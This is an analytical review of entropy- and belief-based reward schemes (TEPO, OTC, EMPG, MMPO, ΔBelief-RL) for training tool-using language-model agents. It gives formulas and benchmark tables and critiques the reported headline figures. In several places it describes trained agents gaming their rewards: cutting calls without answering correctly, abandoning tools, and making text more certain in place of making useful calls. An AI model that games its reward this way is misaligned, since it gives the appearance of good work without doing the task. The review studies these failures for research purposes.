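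A tool call can never lift the multiplier above what the agent gets for making no calls, so it can raise the reward only by improving the answer. Suppose an agent would score 0.4 from memory, and a search lowers entropy 60% of the time, whether or not the answer is good. The search is worth making only if it brings the average F1 above 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If the agent cannot answer a question from memory, any search with some chance of success is worth making. This is a sensible way to reward calls, provided that whether entropy rises or falls is a fair guide to a call's value.

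A correct attempt can be penalized as much as a wrong one if its tool call doesn't lower entropy. Suppose two of four attempts are right, each right attempt made one call, and only one of those calls lowered entropy. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the right attempt whose call didn't lower entropy gets the same negative advantage as the two wrong attempts.

Li and colleagues attribute the reduction in tool calls to the n in the denominator. But the formula does not penalize the number of calls itself, since ten calls that all lower entropy still get the full score. After one call that fails to lower entropy, the agent can even raise its score by making more calls, because two that do lower it take the fraction from 0/1 to 1/2 and then 2/3.

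The dense reward gives every tool call its own score:

r = F1 · (1 + α·I)

I is 1 if the call lowered entropy and 0 if it did not. α sets the size of the bonus, but the paper gives no value for it. The algorithm pools the scores of all calls in all attempts at a question and normalises them as GRPO does. It then assigns each call's advantage to the reasoning just before that call.

Suppose α = 0.5, a fully correct attempt contains one call that lowered entropy and one that raised it, and a wrong attempt contains two calls of any kind. The four calls score 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, which gives advantages of +1.35, +0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. Training still reinforces the entropy-raising call in the correct attempt, but less strongly than the entropy-lowering one, so the dense reward is much gentler than the sparse reward. A wholly wrong answer earns nothing for any of its calls, so a group of failed attempts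 produces no update. This avoids the collapse that occurs when a whole group fails and a tiny step reward alone determines the update.

The takeover can still happen when every answer in a group is fully correct, because the scores then differ only by the bonus. With equal numbers of entropy-lowering and entropy-raising calls, the advantages are +1 and −1 whatever the size of α. In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) describe the same problem for penalties on the number of calls. When every attempt is right, a correct attempt with more calls than average gets a negative advantage, and they report that this destabilises training. They address it by normalising correctness and efficiency separately and capping the efficiency part, whereas TEPO has no such cap.

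The dense formula also pools calls rather than attempts, so a correct attempt with six calls is counted six times in the comparison, and one with no calls is not counted. This may be why agents trained with the dense reward call tools so often.

### Accuracy and number of calls

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with both rewards, and with GRPO, ARPO and AEPO. ARPO and AEPO sample more where entropy is high. Every trained model went through the same fine-tuning first, and the reinforcement learning used eight attempts per question. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five evaluation runs, and the average number of tool calls per question. AIME is a mathematics competition, and the other three benchmarks contain questions that need several searches. Li and colleagues report no AEPO result for Llama.

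| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Average | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 8.7 ± 3.4 | 13.3 ± 4.7 | 47.7 ± 3.3 | 38.5 ± 2.8 | 19.2 ± 1.5 | 25.5 | 1.98 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning only | 24.7 ± 3.4 | 15.3 ± 4.0 | 59.6 ± 1.6 | 56.2 ± 0.8 | 30.2 ± 1.8 | 37.2 | 3.98 |
| Qwen, GRPO | 23.3 ± 3.0 | 20.0 ± 2.1 | 60.3 ± 0.8 | 59.3 ± 0.7 | 31.7 ± 1.3 | 38.9 | 1.97 |
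| Qwen, ARPO | 23.3 ± 2.7 | 24.4 ± 1.6 | 56.8 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 0.9 | 29.8 ± 1.7 | 37.9 | 1.67 |
| Qwen, AEPO | 23.3 ± 4.7 | 22.7 ± 6.8 | 58.3 ± 1.1 | 54.2 ± 1.6 | 31.0 ± 1.7 | 37.9 | 2.96 |
| Qwen, TEPO sparse | 20.0 ± 3.0 | 21.3 ± 1.6 | 60.1 ± 1.0 | 57.5 ± 1.2 | 29.9 ± 1.4 | 37.8 | 1.64 |
| Qwen, TEPO dense | 30.7 ± 4.4 | 30.0 ± 3.7 | 62.1 ± 1.8 | 57.0 ± 1.0 | 32.2 ± 1.8 | 42.4 | 3.99 |
| Llama, original | 4.7 ± 2.7 | 2.0 ± 1.6 | 46.7 ± 0.7 | 25.6 ± 2.9 | 17.3 ± 1.4 | 19.3 | 3.45 |
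| Llama, fine-tuning only | 8.7 ± 2.7 | 7.3 ± 3.3 | 59.4 ± 1.3 | 54.3 ± 1.0 | 29.0 ± 1.1 | 31.7 | 5.42 |
| Llama, GRPO | 13.3 ± 3.7 | 11.3 ± 1.6 | 62.7 ± 0.7 | 62.5 ± 0.5 | 32.1 ± 0.8 | 36.4 | 2.02 |
| Llama, ARPO | 20.0 ± 3.0 | 13.3 ± 3.7 | 63.2 ± 0.9 | 61.1 ± 1.7 | 29.2 ± 1.9 | 37.4 | 1.79 |
| Llama, TEPO sparse | 18.7 ± 4.0 | 12.0 ± 1.6 | 60.6 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 1.6 | 30.2 ± 0.7 | 36.4 | 1.66 |
| Llama, TEPO dense | 18.7 ± 3.4 | 16.7 ± 0.0 | 64.6 ± 1.2 | 61.7 ± 0.9 | 33.4 ± 2.8 | 39.0 | 3.60 |

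Compared with GRPO, the sparse reward cut tool calls by 17% for Qwen and 18% for Llama. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points for Qwen and stayed the same for Llama. This is a decent trade if each call takes a lot of time or money. But ARPO, which does not reward falling entropy, made almost as few calls (1.67 for Qwen, against 1.64 with the sparse reward) with similar or slightly better accuracy.

The dense reward beat GRPO by 3.5 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama. Qwen's entire gain comes from the two AIME sets, which have 30 questions each, so it amounts to about five more correct answers out of 60. On the three search benchmarks, Qwen's gains and losses cancel, and it averages 50.4% with both methods. The AIME sets account for about four fifths of Llama's gain. The standard deviations come from repeated evaluations of one trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs. The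 dense reward may well help with mathematics, where the agent mostly needs a Python interpreter. For search, the evidence of a benefit is weak, and the agent makes about twice as many calls as it does under GRPO.

GRPO alone halved fine-tuned Qwen's number of tool calls, from 3.98 to 1.97, although it rewarded only the answer. The dense reward did not change the number.

The sparse reward had its best result on the deep search tasks, where Qwen3-8B averaged 1.23 calls per question with it, compared with 1.77 with GRPO, 3.21 with AEPO and 4.63 with ARPO. Average accuracy was 9.7% with the sparse reward, 9.9% with the dense one and 9.4% with GRPO. These differences in accuracy mean little, because standard deviations on single benchmarks were as high as 2.5 points. The search tool in these runs covered only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which may be why every method scored so low.

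### Where the headline figures come from

None of these comparisons comes near 72.07%, but the mean of two other percentages matches it to the second decimal. The five Qwen models without TEPO averaged 2.51 calls, 53.2% more than the sparse version's 1.64. The four Llama models averaged 3.17, 91.0% more than 1.66.

A percentage of this kind measures how many more calls the baselines make than TEPO, not how much TEPO reduces the number of calls. If one agent makes 200 calls and another makes 100, the first makes 100% more, but the second makes only 50% fewer. Measured as reductions, the differences are 35% for Qwen and 48% for Llama. Even these figures overstate TEPO's advantage, because the baselines include the fine-tuned models before any reinforcement learning, whose 3.98 and 5.42 calls raise the averages.

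The 22.27% performance gain is a relative gain, again over the average of all the baselines. The dense version scored 19.5% above that average for Qwen and 25.1% above it for Llama. This time the original models, which had no training in tool use and scored 25.5% and 19.3%, lower the average. The relative gains over GRPO are 8.9% and 7.2%.

### What training does to the signal

If an agent earns more when entropy falls after a call, it may learn to make better calls, or it may learn to write more certain text after every call. Li and colleagues collected data that bear on this. They had the judge mark all the calls that three versions of Qwen3-8B made in five runs of the deep search tasks:

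| | Useful calls | Useless calls | Share useful | Entropy change, useful | Entropy change, useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 2,122 | 13,002 | 14.0% | −25.1 | −2.6 |
| TEPO sparse | 551 | 2,814 | 16.4% | −66.8 | −40.5 |
| TEPO dense | 1,008 | 4,435 | 18.5% | −35.5 | −10.2 |

(The entropy changes are in thousandths, averaged over the three benchmarks. The pilot has +2.72 for the useless calls of the fine-tuned model where this table has −2.6, probably because it pooled all calls together.)

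After training with the sparse reward, a useless call lowers entropy by 40.5 thousandths on average, more than the 25.1 for a useful call before training. The reward uses only the sign of the change, which has therefore become a worse guide to the quality of a call. Useful calls still lower entropy by more than useless ones, and the gap has widened slightly, from 22.5 to 26.3 thousandths. A reward that compared each fall with the agent's current average could still use that gap, but a reward given for any fall distinguishes the two kinds of call less well.

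The share of calls that were useful rose slightly, by 2.4 percentage points with the sparse reward and 4.5 with the dense one. The sparse reward eliminated 78% of the useless calls and 74% of the useful ones, so it cut both kinds at nearly the same rate. The dense reward was more selective, eliminating 66% of the useless calls and 52% of the useful ones.

The table lacks a row for GRPO. GRPO also cut the number of calls on these tasks, from 5.65 per question to 1.77, and may have raised the share of useful ones just as much. Without that comparison, the table doesn't show that the entropy reward caused the improvement in quality.

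Other models also make a large share of useless calls. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a judge model examine 221 attempts by newer Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, one of the deep search benchmarks. The judge classed 68% of the calls as removable without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. In a separate test on GAIA with the Bing search engine, Li and colleagues found that most of the useless calls were searches that returned nothing relevant. They concluded that agents need to learn to write better queries.

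### Counting calls directly

A simpler way to reduce tool calls is to reward correct answers that needed few of them. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, did this without any measure of uncertainty. For each question, their program records n, the smallest number of calls in any correct attempt so far. If n is above zero, a correct attempt with m calls earns

r = sin(π · m / (m + n))

This equals 1 when m = n, 0.87 when the agent makes twice as many calls as necessary, and 0.71 when it makes three times as many. A wrong answer earns nothing, because the efficiency reward is multiplied by the correctness reward. When Wang and colleagues added the two instead, the model learned to earn the efficiency reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. TEPO also multiplies its rewards by the quality of the answer.

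Basing the reward on the number of calls reduces calls far more than TEPO does. On HotpotQA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the GRPO version of OTC made 1.01 calls per question, compared with 3.74 for a reproduction of Search-R1, and the share of exactly right answers fell only from 38.0% to 36.6%. Accuracy fell more on harder questions outside the training data. On Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions, calls fell from 3.64 to 0.78 and accuracy from 37.5% to 25.0%.

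Li and colleagues compare the two methods on three search benchmarks, where sparse TEPO gets 38.8% of answers exactly right with 2.24 calls and the GRPO version of OTC gets 26.9% with 1.05. They state that all the baselines use the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, but the OTC figures match those Wang and colleagues published for the base version, which had not gone through TEPO's fine-tuning stage. In TEPO's main results, which use more lenient marking, the fine-tuned model already averaged 48.7% on the same benchmarks, and the sparse reward raised this to 49.2%. The fine-tuning therefore probably accounts for most of TEPO's lead over OTC.

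A reward for few calls can also make an agent stop using its tools. Ye and colleagues reran OTC on GAIA with models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. OTC reduced calls by 39 to 50% while the success rate stayed about the same. But the 27-billion-parameter figures come from an early checkpoint, because after step 300 of that run the agent was making only 0.01 calls per attempt. Once every attempt in a group makes no calls, they all have the same call count, so the efficiency reward gives the agent no reason to start using tools again.

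Sparse TEPO also lets a model avoid the penalty by making no tool calls, since an attempt without calls keeps its full F1 score, while one with a single unlucky call loses all of it. Li and colleagues did not report a collapse in tool use in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues did not rerun TEPO, so its behaviour in larger models is unknown.

Ye and colleagues' own method has two safeguards. It fixes a budget of calls for each question before training, and it penalizes the agent for evidence it never gathered. A correct answer without any calls is therefore penalized as much as one that used the whole budget. Told to make a high effort, their 9-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 43.8% of GAIA tasks with 4.44 calls, compared with 40.2% with 8.26 calls for the untrained model. The drawback is that training needs a successful example attempt for every question.

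### Whether the agent needed the call

The number of tool calls a question needs depends on what the agent already knows, and several groups have tried to build this into the reward. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) sample a group of sixteen attempts at each training question and ban tools in at least two of them, which gives some evidence about whether the model can do without tools. They then scale the penalty for extra calls by the group's success rate, so the penalty can remove at most 12.5% of a reward if two attempts succeed and nearly 94% if fifteen do. With a 7-billion-parameter model on four search benchmarks, this raised the average F1 from 46.8 under GRPO to 51.6 and cut calls from 2.87 to 2.08. The method also gives extra weight to some tokens according to the model's confidence, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. *SAAS* (2026)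 likewise penalises searches only in attempts with fully correct answers, and when a question needs searching, it penalises only the searches beyond the necessary number.

Some tasks call for the opposite approach, rewarding an agent for making more tool calls. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a bonus of 0.5% of the accuracy reward for each call, up to 15% at 30 calls, because an agent using a search engine that depends on exact keywords may need to try many differently worded queries. Suppose an agent finds the page it needs with its tenth query, and the first nine only raised its entropy. LexiHorizon's rule would add 5% to its accuracy reward, while sparse TEPO would cut its score by 90%.

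An agent rewarded for high entropy can also end up making few tool calls. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tried several rewards on the same task, answering questions about images. It reports that ordinary training cut tool use from 20% to 2%, and that rewarding the agent for using its tool raised it to nearly 100% with little gain in accuracy. A bonus for high entropy gave the best accuracy, and tool use was again low by the end of training. A fall in the number of calls is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to judge when it needs one.

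*Search Wisely* (2025) measures both kinds of misjudgement. Its method rewards a correct answer only if the model was confident enough when writing its search queries, so it measures confidence in the query, not in the text that follows the result. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way searched unnecessarily slightly less often than one trained with GRPO (19.9% against 21.1%), and failed to search when it should have much less often (34.7% against 42.0%). That model's larger problem was searching too little, and rewarding fewer calls would make this worse.

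TEPO cannot make this distinction, because it compares two different pieces of text. The agent may be planning before a call and reading a result after it, and the entropy can change for that reason alone. *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (Sun, Wu and Mao, 2026) instead compares versions of the same conclusion. After each search, a program deletes the agent's conclusion and has the model write it again several times, both with and without the retrieved passages, keeping everything else the same, including the query. The program converts the uncertainty of these conclusions into an estimated accuracy, using a curve fitted beforehand to 50,000 search steps with 32 sampled conclusions each. The reward for a search is the estimated accuracy with the passages minus the estimated accuracy without them. The reward for a step without a search is its estimated accuracy minus a fixed reference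 value, so the agent is rewarded for not searching only when its conclusion seems likely enough to be correct.

They compare their method with HiPRAG, which treats a search as redundant if the agent could have reached the same conclusion without it. Their agent searched 20.9% less than HiPRAG's on questions that need one fact and 6.6% more on questions that need several, so it had not merely learned to search less. Accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.3%, where an answer counts as right if it contains the reference string.

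The weak point is the curve, which Sun and colleagues fit to the original model and keep fixed, while the probabilities come from the model in training. If training makes that model more certain about everything, as TEPO did, the curve will overestimate the model's accuracy. The error partly cancels for a search, because it affects both sides of the comparison, but nothing cancels it for a step without a search, so the agent would receive more and more reward for relying on its memory.

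## Rewarding steps that leave a clear next step or a clear memory

TEPO scores a tool call by the text that follows it. In September 2025, Wang and colleagues at ByteDance applied a similar idea to every step of an attempt, not only tool calls. Their method, entropy-modulated policy gradients (EMPG), gives a step a small bonus if the agent is confident when writing the next one. It also changes how strongly training reinforces or penalises each step. Liu and colleagues later rewarded clarity in the notes an agent keeps while reading a long text.

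### Why sure steps get small updates

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. When training reinforces a token, it pushes that token's logit up and the others down. The score function is the list of these pushes before training multiplies them by the advantage. It is 1 − p for the chosen token and −p for each of the others, where p is the token's own probability. Wang and colleagues prove that its squared length, averaged over the choices the model might make, is

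1 − Σ p² = 1 − exp(−H₂)

Here H₂ = −log Σ p² is the Rényi-2 entropy. Like ordinary entropy, it is zero when one choice is certain and highest when all choices are equally likely.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. The average squared length is 0.5 when each action has a probability of 0.5, 0.18 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

The average combines two very different values. When the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, taking the likely action gives 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, while taking the unlikely one gives 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. An agent therefore learns very little from taking an action it was almost sure to take, whether the action was right or wrong.

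Wang and colleagues argue that confident, correct steps get too little reinforcement and that uncertain steps produce large, noisy updates. The first point seems weaker than it sounds, because an action that already has a probability of 0.9 has little room to become more likely. Confident mistakes are a better argument for the method, because an agent that picks the wrong action nine times out of ten gets only a weak correction each time.

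The formula also describes the choice of a single token, but a step contains many. A step with low average entropy can include a few uncertain tokens, which still get large updates. This may explain a result from Wang and colleagues, who studied more than 9,000 steps in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks. They found that even steps that started with low entropy changed considerably in entropy during training. They take this as a reason to adjust whole steps instead of tokens, but it also suggests that the model was learning more from low-entropy steps than the formula implies.

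### The two parts of EMPG

EMPG averages the next-token entropy over each step, meaning one round of reasoning and acting. It then rescales these averages across the whole training batch, so that the surest step has h = 0 and the least sure one has h = 1. If an attempt has the advantage A, its step t gets

A · g(hₜ) + ζ · exp(−hₜ₊₁)

where g(h) is exp(−h) divided by the batch average of exp(−h). (The general formula has two more constants, which Wang and colleagues set to 1.) Finally, the program subtracts the batch average from all these values.

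The factor g rescales each step's update and averages 1, so it shifts weight from uncertain steps to certain ones without changing the total. The most certain step in a batch gets 2.7 times the weight of the least certain. The outcome still determines the update's sign, so certainty alone is not rewarded. In a failed attempt, the most certain steps get the largest penalties, which is how EMPG is meant to counter hallucinated confidence.

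The second term, which Wang and colleagues call the future clarity bonus, does reward certainty. Its weight ζ is 0.1 in their search experiments and 0.05 elsewhere. The bonus depends on how low the next step's entropy is, not on whether the entropy has fallen. With ζ = 0.1, an agent whose entropy stays at h = 0.1 earns 0.090, while one whose entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.5 earns only 0.061. An agent that keeps repeating an action whose result it can predict could earn almost the full bonus every time.

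The bonus also does not depend on whether the attempt succeeds. If a misleading search result makes the agent confident of a wrong answer, the search earns as much as one that makes it confident of the right answer.

Wang and colleagues justify the bonus by deriving it as the gradient of the expected total clarity of an attempt. The derivation is incomplete because it treats the clarity reward as fixed, although that reward depends on the model being trained. The full gradient would include another term that directly lowers the entropy of the next step. Leaving that term out is probably an advantage, because EMPG reinforces the action that led to a clear step, which gives the model a less direct way to become sure of everything.

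### A worked case

Consider an invented batch with one right attempt (A = +1) and one wrong attempt (A = −1), each with three steps, and ζ = 0.1:

| Step | Entropy h | Rescaled advantage | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right attempt, step 1 | 0.5 | +0.87 | 0.04 | +0.91 |
| Right attempt, step 2 | 1.0 | +0.53 | 0.10 | +0.63 |
| Right attempt, step 3 | 0.0 | +1.43 | – | +1.43 |
| Wrong attempt, step 1 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.10 | −0.77 |
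| Wrong attempt, step 2 | 0.0 | −1.43 | 0.06 | −1.37 |
| Wrong attempt, step 3 | 0.5 | −0.87 | – | −0.87 |

(Subtracting the batch average changes each total by less than 0.01.)

In the wrong attempt, step 1 leads to a very confident step 2, so it earns the full bonus of 0.10. This reduces the penalty on step 1, even though the confidence was misplaced. The rescaling partly makes up for this by giving step 2 the largest penalty in the batch. In the right attempt, step 1 leads to the least certain step of all, so it earns a bonus of only 0.04, even though that uncertain step was on the way to the right answer.

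The rescaling has a much larger effect than the bonus in this batch. If both attempts had failed, the advantages would be zero, so rescaling them would change nothing and only the bonus would remain. After the program subtracts the average, the values would lie between −0.05 and +0.05. EMPG does not divide them by their standard deviation, so they stay small. This is an important difference from the GRPO runs in which a tiny step reward took over training and the agents collapsed.

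The last step of an attempt earns no bonus because no step follows it. Subtracting the average therefore makes finishing slightly less attractive than continuing.

### Household tasks and shopping

Wang and colleagues added EMPG to GRPO and to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. They tested it on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to find a product that fits a description. Two other groups have since rerun EMPG as a baseline for their own methods: Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AEM*, and Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*. The table shows success rates in per cent, without and with EMPG:

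| Tested by | Qwen2.5 model and algorithm | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5B, GRPO | 65.6 → 73.7 | 58.2 → 60.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5B, DAPO | 80.8 → 88.1 | 73.2 → 73.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7B, GRPO | 74.8 → 78.5 | 65.6 → 69.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7B, DAPO | 90.0 → 91.6 | 79.6 → 82.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.5B, GRPO | 68.0 → 69.8 | 65.0 → 66.7 |
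| Yu and colleagues | 7B, GRPO | 90.5 → 89.5 | 64.5 → 67.5 |

EMPG helped in all eight of the original comparisons, but the gains on ALFWorld shrank or disappeared in the reruns. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and GRPO, the gain was 8.1 points in the original and 1.8 in the rerun. The reruns may understate EMPG's benefit, because researchers have less reason to tune a rival method than their own. The original gains also varied by task. With the 7-billion-parameter model and GRPO, EMPG raised success at examining objects under a lamp from 43.7% to 75.2% but lowered success at cleaning objects from 88.1% to 74.8%.

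Yu and colleagues also tried EMPG on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The success rate fell from 64.5% to 46.5% on 200 test tasks. The drop is too large to come from the choice of test tasks, though it could reflect an unlucky training run.

Zhao and colleagues tested a similar rescaling without the bonus. Their method, AEM, uses nearly the same formula as g but compares a step's entropy only with those of other steps in attempts at the same task. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and GRPO, AEM reached 76.8% on ALFWorld and 70.6% on WebShop. When they compared entropies across the whole batch, as EMPG does, WebShop success was only 66.1%, close to EMPG's 66.7%. A batch mixes tasks, and an agent is more certain on some than on others, so batch-wide rescaling gives more weight to every step of the more familiar tasks, whether or not those steps mattered.

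These are averages of three runs with standard deviations of up to 2.4 points, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Zhao and colleagues also tried shuffling the weights among the steps of a group, and success fell to 64.8%, about the same as with plain GRPO. Any benefit from the rescaling therefore seems to depend on matching each weight to its own step's entropy.

### Does the bonus encourage exploration?

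Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of EMPG separately only in their Deep Search experiment, which used a 32-billion-parameter model with Bing search and a web page reader. They trained it on 17,000 questions, after removing any that another model answered correctly at least once in five tries without searching. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "In-domain" covers three benchmarks that also supplied training questions, and "out-of-domain" covers two that did not.

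| Training | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 63.5 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| DAPO + rescaling | 63.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| DAPO + bonus | 66.1 | 61.4 | 64.2 |
| DAPO + both (EMPG) | 66.6 | 63.7 | 65.3 |

The bonus alone adds 2.6 points in-domain and 1.6 out-of-domain. The rescaling alone adds 0.2 points in-domain and 3.9 out-of-domain. Adding the bonus to the rescaling gains another 2.9 points in-domain and nothing out-of-domain.

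Wang and colleagues describe the bonus in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their introduction, they say it leads the agent to "purposeful exploration" and compare it to a reward for information gain. In their analysis of the ablation, they call it a "powerful exploitation signal" that reinforces sequences of decisions the agent has already found to be good.

The ablation fits the second description better. A reward that taught an agent to find things out should also help on unfamiliar questions, but the bonus helped most on the kinds of question the agent had trained on. The evidence is thin, though. Bamboogle, one of the two out-of-domain benchmarks, has only 125 questions, so the rescaling's gain of 5.6 points there amounts to seven questions. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of exploration, and the experiment didn't count the agents' distinct queries or measure pass@k, which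 would better show whether they explored more.

The formula gives another reason to doubt the comparison with information gain, because the bonus measures how predictable the agent's own next text is. A search that settles the question makes that text more predictable, but so does habit. A search that refutes the agent's favoured answer will often make the next step less predictable and so earn a smaller bonus, however useful it was. The bonus could still encourage the agent to seek information within an attempt when the useful result also makes the next step clearer. Across attempts, it seems more likely to reduce diversity, since it favours familiar approaches over unfamiliar ones.

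EMPG may also make training more stable. The KL loss, which measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, became erratic in the DAPO run after about 240 steps but stayed low with EMPG. Wang and colleagues evaluated both agents at step 220, so the accuracy figures do not reflect this difference. Wang and colleagues' slides for ICML 2026 list Llama 3.1 8B as an additional model but present the clarity bonus in the same form.

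### Clear memories

In MemAgent, a 2025 design for texts longer than the model's context window, the agent reads the text in chunks of about 5,000 tokens and rewrites a memory of about 1,000 tokens after each one. It then answers from the memory alone, so anything the memory leaves out is lost. An outcome reward shows that the answer was wrong, but not which of perhaps hundreds of rewrites dropped the crucial fact.

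Liu and colleagues address this with Metacognitive Memory Policy Optimization (MMPO), published in May 2026. The model answers the fixed probe question about progress and missing information, and it gets a higher reward when its reply has lower entropy. They call this entropy the belief entropy of the memory.

The aim is to measure how uncertain the true state of the task remains for someone who has only the memory. Belief entropy can stand in for this under three assumptions. First, the model's reply must depend on the state of the task. Second, it must depend on what the memory contains, so that a memory that identifies the state more precisely leaves less for the reply to reveal. Third, the model's phrasing of its reply must vary by about the same amount for both memories being compared.

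These assumptions support the conclusion that a better memory should have lower belief entropy. Training relies on the converse, that a memory with lower belief entropy is better, which does not follow. A memory that plainly states a falsehood can also produce a confident reply. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident summaries may still lead to wrong decisions.

There is evidence that belief entropy is informative. Before it was used in training, it fell over the course of successful attempts and generally stagnated or rose in failed ones. The total fall correlated with accuracy at 0.68. Easy questions could explain part of that correlation, since they produce both clear notes and right answers. A more convincing test compared five attempts at the same question. Choosing the one with the lowest belief entropy improved accuracy without any training.

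### The outcome reward as an anchor

Liu and colleagues add the final answer's score, between 0 and 1, to the reward at every rewrite so that certainty doesn't become the goal. With their weight of 0.5, the belief-entropy part of the reward is at most 0.25. A fully correct attempt with confused notes therefore earns at least 1, which is more than the maximum of 0.25 for a wrong attempt with perfectly clear notes.

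The anchor works only if the answers in a group differ in quality. If they all score zero, the attempts' rewards differ only because of belief entropy, so the agent learns only to sound sure. Even small differences then produce full-sized advantages, because MMPO, like GRPO, divides by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues do not report a collapse, and partial credit for overlapping words makes exact ties less common than a right-or-wrong score would.

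*InfoMem* (2026) avoids the problem by rewarding only successful attempts and by measuring how much the final memory raises the average log-probability per token of the known right answer, compared with no memory. A confident falsehood would lower that probability, so it would not earn a reward. The method has the disadvantage of needing the right answer. It also scores only the final memory, so the reward doesn't show which rewrite lost a fact.

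### Results on long texts

Liu and colleagues compared MMPO with MemAgent trained on outcomes alone. The questions need facts from several passages, hidden among irrelevant text of up to 3.5 million tokens. The table shows accuracy in per cent at six of the ten lengths they tested:

| Model and training | 7K | 56K | 448K | 896K | 1.75M | 3.5M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, outcome only | 81.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
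| 7B, MMPO | 82.4 | 83.0 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 78.9 | 75.2 |
| 14B, outcome only | 80.5 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 75.8 | 78.9 | 71.1 |
| 14B, MMPO | 82.2 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 79.8 | 76.5 |

MMPO scored higher than the baseline at all ten lengths with the larger model and at nine with the smaller one. From 224,000 tokens upwards, the gain averaged about 3.1 points for both models. The baseline scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the test set has 128 questions, so this gain would be about four more correct answers. The gain is consistent enough that it probably isn't due to chance.

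Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that MMPO maintains "97.1% performance" at 1.75 million tokens, which matches the larger model's accuracy at that length divided by its accuracy at 7,000 tokens. By the same calculation, the outcome-only model maintains 98.1%, so the figure doesn't show an advantage for MMPO at that length. MMPO does retain more at 3.5 million tokens, where it keeps 93% of its accuracy and the outcome-only model keeps 88%.

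MMPO also improved a different memory agent, MEM1. On WebShop, its average reward rose from 70.9 to 77.3. After training on pairs of questions, the agent had to answer 16 in one attempt and got 2.43 exactly right instead of 1.97. That is a 23% gain, but the agent still missed most of the questions. The probe added about 12% to training time, and the trained agent does not need it.

### Choosing what the agent should be sure of

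The most informative experiment varied what the agent earned the extra reward for. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with several alternatives and tested it on texts of 56,000 tokens:

| Basis of the extra reward | Correlation with accuracy (size) | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | – | 80.5 |
| Certainty about progress and what is missing | 0.68 | 83.0 |
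| Certainty about what is missing | 0.62 | 82.0 |
| Certainty about the answer | 0.54 | 78.2 |
| Likelihood of the agent's own text, without a probe | 0.41 | 79.1 |
| Certainty in replying to a random question | 0.31 | 80.1 |
| Length of the memory | 0.22 | 79.8 |

Only the rewards that involved missing information beat training on outcomes alone. The reward for certainty about the answer did worst, and in a larger comparison it also fell below outcome-only training at seven of the eight text lengths. Liu and colleagues suggest that it encourages the agent to settle on an answer before it has enough evidence. Asking what is missing carries less of this risk, because an agent halfway through a text can earn the reward by being quite sure that it still needs the name of a film's director, without committing to an answer.

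Certainty about the answer correlated more strongly with accuracy than the last three measures in the table did, but it worked worst as a reward. A measure that tracks success before an agent is trained on it can stop doing so once the agent is rewarded for raising it.

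## Rewarding searches and questions that make the right answer more probable

An agent rewarded for being sure of its answer can earn the reward with a wrong answer. If developers know the right answer, they can instead reward the agent only when it raises the probability it gives that answer. Auzina and colleagues tried this in February 2026 with the game Twenty Questions. Other groups have applied the idea to web searches and to the questions an agent asks its user.

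### Twenty Questions

The method, ΔBelief-RL, trains a questioner with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model answers the questions and decides when the questioner has won. The gain from a turn is the rise in the questioner's log-belief in the secret word. Suppose the secret is "honeycrisp", and its probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.002 when the questioner learns that the secret is a fruit. The gain is log 20, or 3.0 nats. The reward for the turn is

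reward = outcome + λ · max(gain, 0) − penalties

Every turn of a won game receives a reward of 2. The penalties are 0.05 for each turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. With λ = 0.1, the question about fruit earns an extra 0.3. The questioner plays 16 games with the same secret, and each question gets its own advantage, calculated by comparing its turn with the same turn in the other games.

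Auzina and colleagues checked the signal before training on it. When their models read games played by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, the probability they assigned to the secret rose faster in the games that DeepSeek-V3.2 won. In a second test, a program drew eight candidate questions at every turn, simulated the answers and picked the question that raised this probability most. All three models tested won more often this way. The program needs access to the secret, so it can't be used in a real game, but the test shows that asking questions that raise the probability more helps cause wins.

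The table shows results, in per cent, on 433 secrets that the agents had not seen in training. The GRPO baseline assigns one advantage to the whole game and has the same penalty for long games.

| Training | Success, 1.7B | pass@8, 1.7B | Success, 4B | pass@8, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (fine-tuned on examples) | 10.0 | 32.0 | 13.3 | 36.9 |
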